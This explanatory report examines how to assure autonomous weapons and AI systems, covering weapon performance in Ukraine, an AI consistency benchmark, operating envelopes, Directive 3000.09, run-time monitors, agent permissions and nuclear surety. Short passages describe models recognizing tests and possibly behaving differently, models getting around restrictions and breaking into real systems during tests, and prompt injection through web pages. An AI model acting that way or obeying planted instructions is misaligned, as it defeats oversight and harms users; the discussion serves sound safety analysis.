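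Even a fair test of Excalibur in January 2023 would have given a badly wrong forecast of its hit rate in August. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Averages hide this kind of change. *Iskander*, a study of Ukraine's air defenses by the British defense institute RUSI, warns that a percentage encourages readers to imagine a steady chance of success when the data contain abrupt breaks. An average hit rate for Excalibur over the whole period would have been too low for January and far too high for August.

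Other weapons held up better. The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, reached Ukraine in February 2023 and hit its target more than 60 percent of the time for much of the year. Its hit rate dropped within weeks of its arrival, as Russia found that it could not resist jamming, and some bombs missed by three quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered improved kits in May, but Russia strengthened its jamming over the summer, pushing the hit rate to a low in July. Excalibur's crews got no such fix. Ukrainian officials said they reported the problem to Washington, which eventually stopped sending the shells. An American official denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response to jamming.

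The most successful weapon in the Ukrainian assessments was the GBU-39, a small bomb that hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time when aircraft dropped it. Ukraine had been using it for at most about five months, so Russia may not have had time to adapt, and Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were working then to become less effective within a year. A ground-launched version of the bomb was ineffective. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed jamming and tactical and logistical problems for the failure of a weapon that experts identified as the ground-launched version. He said people fighting for their lives will try such a weapon three times and then discard it.

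### Getting an easy question right every time

The standard way to measure an AI model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model usually gets one try at answering. A high score shows that the model can do the task. Someone who wants to automate the task also needs to know whether the model will do it every time, including when the wording changes slightly.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to measure this. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change details such as names, word order or layout but not the logic or difficulty. The researchers collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models.

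Their strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3) / 360

They multiply this figure across the four questions. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 on a family scores only one third, because the question with one mistake contributes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 / 360 = 1/3.

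| Model | One try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 points on the strict score. (Opus would have scored 67.4 percent if its refusals and cut-off answers had counted as correct.) A buyer who looked only at the usual benchmark score could think the two models were nearly interchangeable.

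If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70 percent of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. That makes it more predictable, but it also means asking again won't expose the mistake. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

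Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since they can answer at least one question in nearly every family. This seems too generous for the questions they never get right. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variation, but only 11 out of 324 on the other three. This clear case of brittleness affected models from competing companies, so someone who used a second company's model to check the first might have gotten the same wrong answer twice.

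Extra reasoning helped mostly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its strict score rose from 63.1 to 80.5 percent overall, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision questions. Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models. This share is approximate because another AI model sorted the errors. Some errors involved objects partly hidden behind others, which could be a problem when counting vehicles in a photograph. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed and either solved a familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

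Unlike most weapons tests, the exam was deliberately designed to be unflattering. Its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and chose the variations in a similar way. The scores therefore probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which reduces the bias against them but does not eliminate it.

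People working without tools got 90.8 percent of the final original questions right on one try, less than the best models. They did not answer four versions four times each, so the exam can't show whether people are more consistent than models.

It is also still a test, in which the models answered single questions without tools. Many users now give them long tasks in which one mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, it will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Tools and a chance to check its work could raise that figure. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that the consistency of AI agents has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

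### When a model knows it is being tested

Sparrow missile crews knew whether they were on a test range or in Vietnam, and people often take more care when someone is watching. The missile itself could not detect the difference, but frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use, as GPT-5.2 could in OpenAI's study of simulated deployment.

A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. A model that miscounts coffee mugs probably can't count them any better when it recognizes the test. Recognition is a more serious problem in tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its user or follow a dangerous order, because the model may be able to behave either well or badly. To find out whether recognizing a test changes its choice, testers would have to compare its behavior in tests it recognizes with its behavior in situations it takes to be real.

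OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations makes tests harder to recognize, but it requires real conversations about the situation being tested. Developers have plenty of ordinary requests to replay, but few or no records of a model helping to run a war. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one, as some did in 2026 when they broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations.

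## Limiting where and when a system may act

An armed force that cannot show how a weapon will behave everywhere can restrict it to conditions in which mistakes are unlikely or tolerable. The permitted places, times, targets and conditions make up the weapon's *operating envelope*. A smaller envelope is easier to test, because trials only have to sample the conditions inside it. It can also make a given failure rate acceptable by excluding places where mistakes would do more harm. For example, a gun that sometimes fires at birds is too dangerous to use at an airport, but may be worth using on a warship that is under missile attack with nothing else nearby.

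The weapon still needs assurance, but someone only has to show that it behaves acceptably within the limits on where and when it may act, and that it will stay within them.

### What an envelope needs

Israel has had the Harpy, a drone that hunts radar transmitters, since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A military could, for example, let a similar drone attack without human approval, but only inside a square 10 kilometers on a side and only for 30 minutes.

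A drone has to be able to sense the limits on where and when it may act. Position and time work well as limits because a satellite receiver and a clock measure them directly. "Only where there are no civilians" would be a better rule, but the drone has no instrument that measures whether civilians are present.

Something other than the targeting software has to enforce the boundary. If one program both picks the targets and checks whether the drone is still inside the square, a single bug can break both functions. A separate timer that disarms the warhead after 30 minutes works regardless of what the targeting software does.

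Something must also limit the harm the drone can do inside the square, since the boundary doesn't make the drone more accurate there. A small warhead helps, and so does the commander's choice of a square without an airport.

Finally, the drone needs a safe state to fall back to when it reaches the edge of its permitted area or loses its satellite signal. It might fly out to sea and ditch. Safe states are harder to find for other machines. A ship's gun can stop firing, which protects friendly aircraft but exposes the ship, and an airplane can't stop in midair.

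### Ship defenses that fire on their own

American and allied warships carry Phalanx, a gun with its own radars, as a last defense against missiles. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the final 1,500 meters, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds. Nobody can identify a target, get permission and aim in that time. In automatic mode, Phalanx therefore needs no further orders to search for targets, track them, fire and check whether it has hit them.

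The Phalanx gun, which can automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship, identifies them by a crude definition. Its radars measure whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether its path leads to the ship. The gun can measure every part of that definition, and few harmless objects at sea fit it. The crew decides when to switch on automatic mode and can switch it off. Cutouts stop the gun from firing into the ship's own structure. The magazine holds about 1,550 rounds and the gun fires about 75 a second, so it runs out after about 20 seconds of firing.

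Phalanx has worked in combat. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used it to shoot down a Houthi missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. But Phalanx has also hit friendly ships. During a 1989 exercise, the gun on the *El Paso* shot down a target drone, fired at it again as it fell, and killed an officer on the *Iwo Jima*. In the 1991 Gulf War, the gun on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile, and several rounds struck the *Missouri*. In both cases the gun fired at something that met its criteria, which did not cover what was behind the target.

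The Aegis combat system, on American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles that can reach targets many miles away, in airspace that airliners also use. Because it can act over a much larger area, it needs finer rules. Before or during an operation, the crew enters *doctrine statements*, which describe a class of objects and how the system should respond to them. A statement might cover anything within set limits of range, bearing, altitude and speed that doesn't answer the radio query used to identify friendly aircraft. The captain can have Aegis recommend a shot, prepare one for approval, or fire unless somebody stops it. Full automation is mainly for attacks with more missiles than people could handle one at a time. A key-operated switch can also break the firing circuit, whatever the computer is doing.

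Doctrine statements let a captain adjust the system's limits to the day's conditions, which a manufacturer can't do. They also depend on the captain's judgment about which measurements distinguish an attacker from everyone else. People can get such measurements wrong too, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* did in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner.

### The directive on autonomy in weapons

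The Pentagon adopted a general policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets itself, but it attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

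Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must fall back to a safe state by breaking off the attack or getting more input from the operator before continuing. But the directive doesn't set a maximum duration or distance, or explain how a weapon should detect that it can no longer stay within its limits. A clock is enough to enforce a time limit. If the commander intended to attack only the tanks that scouts saw that morning, the weapon would have to tell those tanks from others, which is much harder.

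The directive also requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. It defines "minimize" as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, rather than to the lowest possible level, which would require never firing. This definition openly accepts some risk, which is probably unavoidable for a weapon, but it leaves officials to decide how much is acceptable.

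Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons projects before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. At the first review, they check that the design can stay within the limits of time and area, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the planned tests are strict enough given the damage an error could do.

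Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check the test results and confirm that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, its incoming data and the way troops use it. They also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, which suggests that the Pentagon doesn't expect testing to find every problem. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

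Phalanx and Aegis can avoid the senior review because they closely fit an exemption for weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, or a base with people on it, against attacks that are very fast or overwhelming in number. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The targets must be equipment, such as missiles or drones, not people. Each condition removes some of the ways an error could kill someone. The weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review.

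A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The reasoning is weaker there, because if an uncrewed boat's gun mistakenly holds its fire, the Navy loses a boat, whereas the same mistake on a crewed destroyer may kill hundreds of sailors. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal ones.

An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said the policy does not prohibit developing any particular weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks and wanted stronger rules. A separate Breaking Defense article reported that the 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits on development.

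Even people in charge of weapons have misunderstood what the directive requires. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responded that there was no such requirement. The 2023 text doesn't contain one either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't define "appropriate". Yet in 2026 a defense official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. If officials believe a safeguard exists when it doesn't, they may see less need for others.

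It is hard to judge how well the senior review works. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied deploying one. The weapons with a long public record are mostly defensive ones that are exempt from the review.

### The update ordered in June 2026

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by early September. As of early December, no new version appears to be public, and the 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished an update without releasing it.

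Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

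A law would be harder to change than the directive. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the review process law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses.

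These requirements are more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The file of near misses would be especially useful because near misses are more common than disasters. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work against an adapting enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

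### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

*Run-time assurance* builds the limit into the machine, rather than imposing it from outside as a directive does. A complicated controller, which engineers may be unable to verify, runs the machine in normal operation. A much simpler monitor tracks the machine's behavior and switches control to a simple backup just before the machine would leave a safe set of conditions. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism, but not the complicated controller.

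The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out in a tight turn. Earlier systems sounded a warning, which can't help an unconscious pilot. The newer system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system takes over, performs the maneuver, and returns control to the pilot.

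The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed, so the switching point depends on how much height the recovery uses. For an aircraft that is already upright and keeps a constant speed, the loss is approximately

Δ*h* = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

where *v* is the speed, *γ* the angle of the dive, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *n* the strength of the pull-up in multiples of *g*. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 meters per second that pulls 5 *g* loses about 450 meters before it levels out. Each second it spends rolling upright first costs almost 180 more. At twice the speed, the pull-up alone takes 1,800 meters. The real system models the aircraft in more detail, but the principle is the same. It doesn't need to know why the aircraft is diving.

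The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. It therefore acts later than a competent pilot would, and the pilot can override it. Fighter pilots fly low and steep on purpose, and they would probably have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving at least ten pilots. One was a student who blacked out in a turn over Arizona in 2016. The aircraft dived while the instructor, flying another aircraft, shouted over the radio to pull up, and then the system pulled it out of the dive. Some of the other pilots might have recovered without help, so the count isn't exact, but the evidence is much better than a tally of intercepted missiles because the aircraft record their own flight. The system does not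 protect against engine failure or a collision with another aircraft, for example, and it is off when the landing gear is down.

The same arrangement can restrict a learned controller. In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let AI programs fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. The programs had to stay within flight limits, and safety pilots on board could switch the programs off but never had to during the dogfights.

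Ground avoidance suits this method unusually well. The ground stays where the map shows it, engineers can use physics to predict the recovery, and flying level well above the terrain is nearly always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby favor guarding AI with simpler components that engineers can verify, but they point out that many guards would themselves need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A monitor that stops a drone from hitting hospitals has to recognize hospitals, so it is about as hard to verify as the drone's own targeting software.

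### How envelopes fail

An enemy can deceive a system while it stays within its operating limits. If the enemy knows that a gun fires at fast objects approaching the ship, it can use cheap decoys to exhaust the gun's ammunition, and a weapon that moves below the speed threshold may get through. False satellite signals of the kind Russia has used in Ukraine could cause a drone to calculate that it is still inside its permitted area after it has left. A timer or a motion sensor that doesn't rely on satellites would limit how far the drone could stray, which is another reason to enforce a boundary in more than one way.

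Other boundaries become unclear as the situation changes. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a specific formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm was semi-autonomous at launch because the commander chose a specific group. If the drones now search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to that group, they are making a choice the commander did not make. The Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether they may do this. Limiting the drones to the original area would reduce the harm but would not show which tanks had belonged to the group.

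A boundary may also be missing because nobody knew it was needed, even if it would be easy to sense. The missile classifier that failed on overhead images could have had a limit on viewing angle, since an aircraft can measure where its sensor is pointing. But someone would first have had to discover that the angle mattered, if it did.

People may also be tempted to widen an envelope that has worked. The Army widened Patriot's from aircraft to ever faster missiles, beyond what its tests had covered. Success inside the old limits is a persuasive argument for relaxing them, even though it provides little evidence of how the system will perform outside them. To prevent this, the directive requires a new review after a substantial change, but a series of small changes might never look substantial.

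Limits on a system are easiest to widen when only a rule enforces them. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to strike. If only a setting or a procedure requires this, a commander who loses the radio link in a battle has a strong reason to change it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system reaches the troops, and calls for Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also proposes allowing fully autonomous attack only as an exception for particular missions.

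In 2026 officials pushed for faster and wider use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to speed up adoption across the armed forces. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) says it should begin operating on October 1, 2027. When Hegseth issued a directive on counter-drone weapons, a spokesperson said the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Buying systems faster doesn't have to mean loosening the limits on where and when they may act, but it leaves less time to work out what those limits should be.

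### Permissions for frontier models

Developers of frontier models already use envelopes. With *staged access*, a developer releases a new model gradually or limits its most dangerous abilities to people it has vetted. A company that runs a model as an agent can choose the agent's tools and permissions. It might let the agent read a database but not change it, visit only approved websites, and spend no more than a fixed sum, and require it to ask a person before deleting anything. The company can also run the agent in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems.

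In some ways, software boundaries are better than military ones. A computer can check exactly which file an agent has requested, without interference from fog or jamming. The operating system can also refuse the request regardless of what the model writes. A prompt instruction to stay out of the payroll files is much weaker because it works only if the model obeys it. Frontier models have sometimes found ways around restrictions, so the enforcing software needs testing too.

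Limits on harm are less reliable. A company that runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with a spending cap of $100 a day, could lose $1 million in a day if they all make the same mistake. A chatbot can usually stop safely by not answering, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. The agent therefore needs backups and a way to undo its work, although some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

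The envelope of a general agent is hard to define mainly because permissions apply to actions, while harm often depends on what the actions mean. Permission to send email covers both a lunch invitation and a fraudulent invoice, and permission to write and run programs covers almost anything the computer can do. Permissions that may be harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and post to a website can publish the files. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, even ignoring the order in which the agent uses them.

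An attacker can exploit an agent without breaking through any boundary. If the agent reads web pages, the attacker can hide instructions in one to try to make it misuse its legitimate permissions, much as a decoy draws fire from a gun that is working properly. A company could use a second model to judge whether each action makes sense, but that model would be unverifiable too. Even one from another company might miss some of the agent's mistakes, because models from different companies sometimes make the same ones.

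The Pentagon's directive is little help with such agents. It excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it would not require senior review for an agent that breaks into computer networks, or perhaps for one that draws up a list of targets for people to approve. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that plan and carry out multi-step military actions would fit. A House committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change."

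An agent with one job is much easier to contain than a general assistant. An agent that copies figures from invoices into a table needs to read one folder and write to one file, and it doesn't need email or internet access. Its owner can list its permissions in an afternoon. Someone who buys a general assistant wants it to handle tasks that haven't come up yet, so they can't list the permissions it will need.

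## Nuclear weapon surety as a model of assurance

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and must never detonate at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters. *Surety* means the combined safety, security and positive control of nuclear weapons.

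In practice, "always" is much less strict than "never". The required reliability is often 0.9 or higher, so as many as one weapon in ten may fail to work. The permitted chance of an accidental detonation is one in a million or one in a billion, depending on the circumstances. These figures come from a talk by Jill Hruby, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* summarizes the talk.

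Sandia can check reliability by sampling. Each year it takes about 13 weapons of each type, removes the nuclear explosive, and crashes, burns or soaks the rest. Two years of these tests give at least a 90 percent chance of finding any defect that affects a tenth of the weapons. But a sample of 26 has less than a 3 percent chance of including a defect that affects one weapon in 1,000, so the "never" requirement needs another kind of evidence.

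Tests of the crews don't measure the chance of a mistaken attack either. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a military instruction that requires estimates of how likely crews are to receive a valid launch order and complete every step in time. Planners separately calculate whether the weapon will reach its target. That calculation assumes a valid order, which is reasonable for planning an attack.

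### Four safeguards over North Carolina

The "never" requirement was fairly easy to meet in early bombs. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, usually in the bomb bay during flight. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the material inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were easier to maintain and could fit on missiles, but crews now had to trust switches, rather than a separate capsule, to prevent an unintended nuclear detonation.

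In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver describes how the switches could go wrong. Many had a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the airplane. A crew member was supposed to supply the voltage by flipping a control, but a loose wire could supply it too. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure to confirm that the bomb was falling, but they could not distinguish a bomb the crew had released from one that had fallen out of a wreck.

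On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two nuclear bombs fell. One came down by parachute, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety devices. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, later wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He also knew of weapons that had flown with the same kind of switch already in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error.

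Goldsboro is an example of a *common-cause failure*, in which one event or flaw defeats several safeguards at once. The four devices were not independent, because a bomber breaking up in midair can do to a bomb much of what a deliberate release does. If each device had failed independently in one accident out of 100, exactly three would have failed in only about one accident out of 250,000.

Other accidents exposed the bombs to conditions nobody had designed for. In 1964 a bomber in Indiana slid off an icy runway and burned, so its five weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) cites this case to explain why engineers stopped designing for a list of expected accidents and looked for principles that would also cover unexpected ones.

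In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four nuclear bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, destroying four bombs and contaminating the ice. The next day the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on continuous alert.

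None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, and military spokesmen called one "essentially impossible." The record was too weak to support that claim. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. By the calculation for perfect test records, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion rule out only a risk above about 9 percent per accident. The evidence is weaker still because the nuclear capsule wasn't in the bomb in several of the early accidents.

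### The Walske criteria

Before 1968, a typical requirement limited the chance of premature detonation to one in a million, without specifying what that figure applied to. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts how Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, noticed the problem. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was one in 100, which Walske thought no politician could accept.

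On March 14, 1968, Walske issued a standard with units. It limits the probability that malfunctioning components will cause a premature nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its launch or pre-arming signal:

| Conditions | Highest permitted probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion | Per weapon, over its lifetime |
| Accidents and other abnormal conditions | 1 in 1 million | Per weapon, per accident or exposure |

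For 10,000 weapons, the first limit holds the total risk in normal conditions to one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The letter allowed a higher risk, one in 10,000, between a missile's launch and the final arming signal. A companion rule, one-point safety, requires that if a weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million.

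Abnormal conditions are those in which nobody expects the weapon to remain fully reliable, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire aboard ship. The "never" requirement still applies in these conditions, even though "always" does not. A nuclear detonation is defined as a release of more energy than four pounds of TNT. By that definition, the accidents at Palomares and Thule did not violate "never", because they spread plutonium without any nuclear yield.

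Wolfgang presents the criteria as a response to those two accidents, which surely added urgency, but Stevens dates Walske's discussions with Sandia engineers to 1967, before Thule. The engineers told Walske they were already aiming for one in a million per weapon per accident. Walske added a written requirement, a unit and a much lower limit for normal conditions.

According to Weaver, a new safety group at Sandia concluded that nobody could calculate whether existing weapons met the numerical target, because too few had been in accidents and too many kinds of accident were possible. The group began burning and breaking components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers filled a room with burned circuit boards and showed it to visiting officials.

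### Strong links and weak links

Within about two years the group had a new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It uses what engineers call *isolation*, which means keeping the parts essential to detonation inside a metal enclosure that blocks electrical energy, whether from lightning, a power line or a short circuit.

The weapon still has to work, so the enclosure needs an entrance. A *strong link* is a mechanical switch that keeps the entrance closed and can survive severe accidents. It opens only to a *unique signal*, a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. A steady 28 volts from a loose wire won't open it, and any wrong pattern locks it shut. A sequence of 24 pulses, each long or short, can take almost 17 million forms, and engineers choose patterns that are unlike anything lightning or static electricity produces.

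Modern weapons have two strong links with different patterns. A person must enter the first pattern, which the weapon does not store. The second usually comes from sensors that recognize the weapon's expected flight path, such as the acceleration of a missile launch followed by passage through space. If a truck carrying a warhead catches fire, the strong links receive neither pattern.

A fire can eventually destroy any switch or enclosure. Designers therefore add a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails early and permanently. It might contain a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong links fail. Wolfgang compares the two to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The ice cream melts, disabling the weapon, before the lock softens. Ideally the weak link sits beside the strong link so that both get equally hot.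 The design takes advantage of a common cause, since the fire that threatens the strong link also disables the weapon.

The engineers need to know which of two materials fails first over a wide range of fires. They can find this out in a furnace, without predicting the fire in detail or conducting a nuclear test.

### What independence is worth

Showing through tests that a single safety device fails no more than once in a million times would take far more copies than any weapons program builds. Wolfgang explains that engineers instead combine devices that each fail no more than once in 1,000 times. In a simplified design, three such switches in a row reduce the chance that all of them fail under normal conditions to one in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). For an accident, the designers assume that one switch is already lost, so the chance that the remaining two, called strong links,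 both fail is one in a million.

This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the first barrier fails with probability *p*, and a share *c* of its failures also defeat the second barrier. The rest of the time, the second fails by itself with probability *q*. The probability that both fail is then

*p*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*]

If *p* and *q* are both 1/1,000 and *c* is zero, the answer is one in a million. If *c* is 1 percent, it becomes 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 11 in a million. A connection that matters in only one failure out of 100 therefore makes the system eleven times as dangerous. Making the second barrier ten times as reliable would only lower the total from 11.0 to 10.1 in a million. To reduce the risk much further, the engineers would have to find and remove the connection.

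Engineers can't find out whether a weapon's two safety barriers share a weakness just by running the system and waiting. About 3,000 trials of each barrier without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each. But to show that the second barrier is equally dependable when the first has failed, they would have to observe about 3,000 failures of the first, which would take some three million trials. It is much quicker to break the first barrier deliberately, by burning, crushing or electrocuting it, and see whether the second holds, though this only tests the ways of breaking it that somebody thought of.

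The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Perfect Record* points out that assessors of nuclear weapon safety have little data on an event that has never happened, cannot consider every scenario and must rely on subjective judgments, which may give human error too little weight. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore best read as a conclusion from physics, component tests and an argument for independence, rather than as a measurement.

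### Codes and a second person

Strong and weak links protect against accidents, but a person with the right signals could still set off a weapon without permission. Preventing this is a separate task called use control. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps crews from arming or launching a weapon until they enter the correct code. Missile and bomber crews also need an authorization code from outside, which they receive only after the president orders an attack.

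Under the *two-person rule*, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two people must be present, each with clearance and enough knowledge of the task to notice if the other does something wrong. The Pentagon screens them beforehand through background investigations, medical evaluations and interviews, and keeps checking on them afterward.

The Walske criteria cover malfunctioning components in the absence of arming signals, so they don't quantify the risk that a crew is disloyal or that a president orders an attack because of a false warning. Two people are not independent in the way that two switches can be, since they may have the same training, hear the same wrong report or trust each other.

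### Why half the weapons still lacked the new design in 1990

In his letter, Walske assured the weapons laboratories' parent agency that the standard was not expected to add development time or cost. That may have been true of new weapons, but changing the old ones was expensive. Weaver writes that almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration to fully meet the new design, and that the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay. They mostly waited until old weapons were retired or came in for modernization. In 1990, more than 20 years after the letter, only half the stockpile had the new safety features.

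The military also feared that safety devices would stop weapons from working, since each device that must operate before a detonation is another part that can fail. When Sandia proposed adding sensing switches to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that they would reduce reliability. The concern was valid, though perhaps minor. If a weapon works 90 percent of the time, adding a switch that works 99 percent of the time lowers the weapon's reliability to 89.1 percent. Commanders might reasonably dislike losing even that much, especially when they cannot see the accidental explosions that the switch prevents.

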